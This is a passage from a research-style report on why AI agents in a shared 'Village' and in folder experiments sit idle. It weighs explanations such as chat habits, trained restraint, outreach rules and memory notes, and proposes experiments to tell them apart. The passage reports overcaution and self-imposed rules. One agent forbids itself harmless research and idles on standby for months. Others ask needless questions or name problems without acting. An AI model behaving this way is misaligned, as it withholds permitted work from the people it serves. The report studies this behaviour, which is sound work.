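These differences between models were also fairly stable. The researchers ranked the models by how often they produced something in the nearly empty folder and again in the folders full of work. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They also repeated the "Do what you want." runs in the budget folder, and nine of the ten models had the same most common outcome as before. (A newer version of Claude Sonnet had replaced the original.)

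Chat training in general therefore can't explain why one model works and another idles. Differences in how developers do chat training may explain it, if some methods leave a stronger habit than others. But that explanation could fit almost any result unless someone predicts in advance which methods will lead to idling.

### Rival explanations

At least five other factors could explain some of the idling, and they can combine. For example, an agent may start waiting for one reason and then keep waiting because of its notes.

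| Explanation | What it explains | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chat habit | Agents that named a problem and said they needed an instruction | Agents that reread files in silence, and Terra's refusals |
| Trained restraint | Luna's caution with strangers | Terra's ban on harmless research |
| Outreach rules | Luna's unsent follow-ups | Terra's missing videos, and idling in the folders |
| Inherited memory notes | Waits that last for weeks | The first decision to wait, and idling in fresh runs |
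| A leader in charge | GPT-5.1's and Luna's standby during the census | Waits before November 11 |
| Running out of ideas | The end of o3's scavenger hunt, and the drop in effectiveness after the obvious tasks | Agents that named problems and left them alone |

#### Trained restraint

Restraint is hard to tell apart from a chat habit because both can lead an agent to ask before it acts. Unlike a chat habit, though, restraint is something developers train on purpose. OpenAI says Astra is good at "exercising care, respecting task boundaries". But OpenAI also supplies a prompt instructing Astra not to add warnings, approval steps or compliance checklists "due to hypothetical risk", so some customers presumably get more caution than they want. Luna showed similar caution when it asked eight questions about a proposed Discord bot, although it ran on an earlier model.

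An agent with well-judged restraint should hesitate most over steps that are hard to undo. OpenAI similarly advises that GPT-5 should be much readier to check with the user before making a payment than before running a search. Luna's behaviour roughly fits this pattern, since a message to a stranger is hard to take back. Terra also banned itself from doing research and checking analytics, which change nothing, so its behaviour doesn't fit. Agents said the files should be left as they were in only 0.8% of the open-ended folder runs. They don't always state their reasons, but this figure gives little support to the idea that restraint was the main cause there.

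#### Outreach rules

The Village's rules on outreach give agents a reason to hold back from contacting people. Tekofsky says that when staff asked agents to perform acts of kindness in December 2025, some people saw the agents' unsolicited thank-you emails as spam.

An agent might also apply such a rule too broadly, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with its week's break from outreach. But Terra didn't need to contact anyone to make another video, and the agents in the folders had nobody to contact.

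#### Memory notes

Notes can explain why an agent keeps waiting, but not why the agent wrote down the rule to wait. OpenAI recently confirmed that written instructions can stop an agent, warning that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file may cause Astra to "pause and block work early". It strongly recommends that developers check every file the model can read.

Terra's notes were full of absolute wording. Its rule about inferring views, for example, began with "never", which left later sessions no room for judgment. OpenAI advises developers to keep such words for rules that must always hold, such as safety rules, and not to use them for decisions about when to ask or keep working.

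OpenAI also suggests finding the cause of a pause by asking the model to name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop. Village staff could have asked Terra to do this and then edited the quoted line. That would have tested the effect of the notes more directly than asking Terra whether standby was a good idea.

#### A leader in charge

An agent that shows no chat habit when working alone may show one under a leader. When a leader hands out the work, the agent's situation resembles a chat, with one side making requests and the other fulfilling them. This may be what happened to GPT-5.1 in the census. But an agent with no chat habit would also wait if told to.

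An agent's role can also have the opposite effect. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI warns may stop to ask questions, was one of the leaders of the census and readily told other agents to hold.

#### Running out of ideas

Terra probably didn't stop for lack of ideas. On its first day, it answered a worksheet question about what it would do with a free day in the Village. According to AI Digest, it proposed a small field guide to ordinary pavement, covering moss, litter and repair seams, which it would turn into a map using other agents' observations. This would have made a good Short for its channel, Terra Contour. One idea isn't enough for four months of videos, but Terra published only three videos in that time.

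In the folders too, GLM-4.5-Air identified problems but didn't try to fix them, so its difficulty was in acting on ideas rather than coming up with them.

### Experiments that would separate them

#### The same agent with its memory erased

AI Digest could give Terra's November notes to some new copies of its model and compare them with new copies that have no notes. Tekofsky mentions that retired agents can return with their memory intact, so staff can already save and restore notes. All the copies would need new accounts and could not have access to the old chat, or they might see Terra's four months on standby and stay on standby too.

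The test wouldn't need many copies if the effect is large. Suppose nine of ten copies with Terra's notes publish nothing in their second week, and one of ten without the notes does the same. If the notes made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 900 tries.

Staff could also give Terra's notes, with the names changed, to an agent on a different model, such as Grok 4.5. If Grok also went on standby, the notes would be enough to produce that behavior despite large differences in training.

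#### The same base model with and without chat tuning

The most direct test of the chat-habit hypothesis would compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a chat-tuned version of the same model. If the hypothesis is right, the chat-tuned version should stop or ask for instructions more often when given an open-ended prompt. Nobody seems to have run this test on idling.

The main difficulty is that a base model may be unable to use the tools at all. Even Gemma-3-12B, which is instruction-tuned, gave responses that the software couldn't read in 54.7% of its turns in the nearly empty folder, so Kozachek and Srivastava left it out of some comparisons. A base model would probably do worse, and a researcher could easily mistake its failure to use the tools for idling.

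One solution is to train both versions on the same recordings of agents at work until they use the tools equally well. Some recordings would have to show an agent finishing one job and choosing another. If they all began with a user's request and ended with a report, both versions would learn the habit under test. Apertus-8B would suit the experiment because its training process is fully open. The researcher could also test the model at several points during chat tuning, as Liu and colleagues did during agent training, to see whether asking and idling increase together.

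A variation would test the effect of handing control back to the user after each answer. It would train two copies of the model on the same chats, except that in one copy's chats the assistant often goes on to a useful next step after answering. If that copy idled much less, it would suggest that where the training examples end matters more than what they contain.

#### The same goal run alone

Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, a single agent was usually about as effective at a Village goal as the whole Village. A solo run is therefore a fair test of whether Terra's waiting depended on the other agents. It would have no leader, no reports about Terra to correct and no outstanding EgoNight correction. If several solo copies of Terra still stopped after one or two videos, none of these would be necessary to explain the waiting.

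Luna needs other agents to pursue its goal, so it would have to keep its outside access. Staff could instead recruit people and agents who agree to receive its messages, and automatically approve every message to them. If Luna still waited for a personal invitation, the outreach rules wouldn't be enough to explain its caution.

#### An empty answer and a spare copy

The public-service folders could also help distinguish a chat habit from restraint. Researchers could let the agents ask questions but answer every one with "Use your judgment." Each agent would then get a reply from the user but no information about the work. If an agent then starts on one of the problems, it probably needed only a go-ahead.

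Other agents could get a spare copy of the folder and a command that restores the original. If they did much more than agents without the spare copy, the agents without it were probably holding back to avoid damaging the records. If agents named a problem and still did nothing, even with both the reply and the spare copy, their inaction would need a different explanation.
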